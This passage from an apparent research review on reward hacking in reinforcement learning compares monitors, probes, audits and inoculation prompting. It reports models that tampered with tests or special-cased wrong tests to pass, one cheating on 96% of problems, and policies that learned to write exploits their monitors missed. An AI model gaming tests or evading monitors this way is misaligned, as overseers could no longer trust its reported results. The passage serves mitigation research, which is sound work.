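Three runs per setting are too few to compare the settings closely. If one of six runs was going to fail regardless of the monitor, there was a 50% chance that it would be one of the three with the 90%-accurate monitor. An exploit earned 1.4 points on average with the 70%-accurate monitor, yet no run with a penalty exceeded 20% exploitation. The difference between the probe and the 90%-accurate monitor could easily be due to chance.

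*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) repeated the comparison with ten runs per setting, twice as many steps and new monitors. This time, monitors with random errors at 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than a probe and an AI judge of similar or higher accuracy. The policy couldn't predict random errors, but it learned to write exploits that the probe and the judge missed.

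The new probe was trained on other tasks, whereas the original was trained on exploits of this loophole. Wong and colleagues also suppressed exploitation with a probe trained on exploits from earlier runs of the same task. Both studies therefore suggest that a monitor's accuracy before training matters less than whether the policy can learn the monitor's mistakes. A developer can train a probe like the original only after seeing the exploit.

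Wong and colleagues also found that adding easier problems could reduce exploitation. This fits the earlier bluffing example, in which a policy gains nothing by bluffing on questions it can answer.

### Correct outcomes, wrong reasons

Exploits can also enter through the examples a model imitates before reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on a number puzzle in which a program could either find the answer or tamper with the test. They first collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of these passed by cheating, and the filter couldn't remove them because it relied on the same test.

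Two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning alone. Several more did so after first being trained to imitate starting examples, which included cheating that a faulty test had let through. One 7-billion-parameter model ended up cheating on 96% of problems, though Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated. Checking the starting examples against the true answers would have taken little effort in this case and would have removed the ones that cheated.

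But the reasoning behind a correct answer can still teach a bad habit. A 2025 experiment tested this with GPT-4o-mini on programming problems that each included one wrong test. To pass every test, a program had to treat the wrong one as a special case. The experimenters told the model to pass the tests even if this meant cheating, and it did so 28% of the time. They kept only honest solutions, 146 in all, and removed the instruction to cheat from the prompts. They then trained the model on the edited prompts and the honest solutions, including its written reasoning.

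When the experimenters removed the request to cheat from the training prompts, the model cheated more than before on new problems of the same kind, even though every program it had imitated was honest. Cheating fell when they left the request in. Inoculation prompting instead adds a request for bad behaviour before training, so that the model connects the behaviour with the request. Here, with the request removed, the reasoning it had prompted became the model's normal response to ordinary problems.

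Other researchers questioned whether the data were clean, since an AI judge had done much of the filtering. One of the experimenters replied that they had also read many of the solutions and removed two or three cheats the judge had missed. With so few examples, it seems unlikely that many cheats remained.

The reasoning is a bigger problem for the claim that the labels were perfect. Half of the examples included a mention of the tests, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% included a remark that one test was wrong. A standard that covered reasoning as well as programs would have rejected some of these examples. The experimenters agreed that training on the programs alone would be a valuable check but hadn't done it.

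The same examples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already cheated often. In every model, though, removing the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it. The experiment used imitation, not reinforcement learning, and the experimenters don't think this mechanism explains why leading models cheat today. Still, it shows that labelling outcomes correctly may not be enough if training also reinforces the reasoning that led to them.

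### How the options compare

None of these studies compared an intervention with better labels at the same cost, so any ranking is partly a matter of judgement. The methods also overlap, because an audit provides better labels for a few chosen outputs and a monitor is a second, cheaper labeller. The table includes corrected losses, described earlier, for comparison.

| Option | Errors it addresses | Main cost | Strength of evidence |
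|---|---|---|---|
| More raters per item | Random errors | A full extra label for each rater | Strong, if errors are independent |
| Better-informed raters or cleaned data | Random errors, and shared ones that the checkers can recognise | Time, expertise and tools | Moderate, with few tests of the resulting policies |
| Corrected losses | Random errors | An estimate of the error rate, and more data | Strong in theory, with modest gains in practice |
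| Drift penalty or early stopping | Any error that takes a large change in the policy to exploit | Less learning from correct labels | Strong that over-optimisation occurs, mixed on when a penalty helps |
| Gradient regularisation | Exploits with narrow peaks | Little extra computing | Limited to small models |
| Averaging reward models | Flaws that differ between reward models | Training several reward models | Proof that it helps, but not against shared bias |
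| Penalising flagged outputs | Exploits that the monitor recognises | Worse performance when the monitor is inaccurate | Moderate, from controlled tests on small models |
| Discarding flagged outputs | The same exploits, less reliably | Less training data, but a smaller loss of performance | Weaker, with three runs per setting |
| Auditing approved outputs | Exploitable errors that the auditors can recognise | Correct labels for a share of outputs | Proof and small experiments with perfect audits |
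| Inoculation prompting | Predictable errors that the developer can describe | The behaviour may return under similar prompts | Moderate for imitation, mixed for reinforcement learning |
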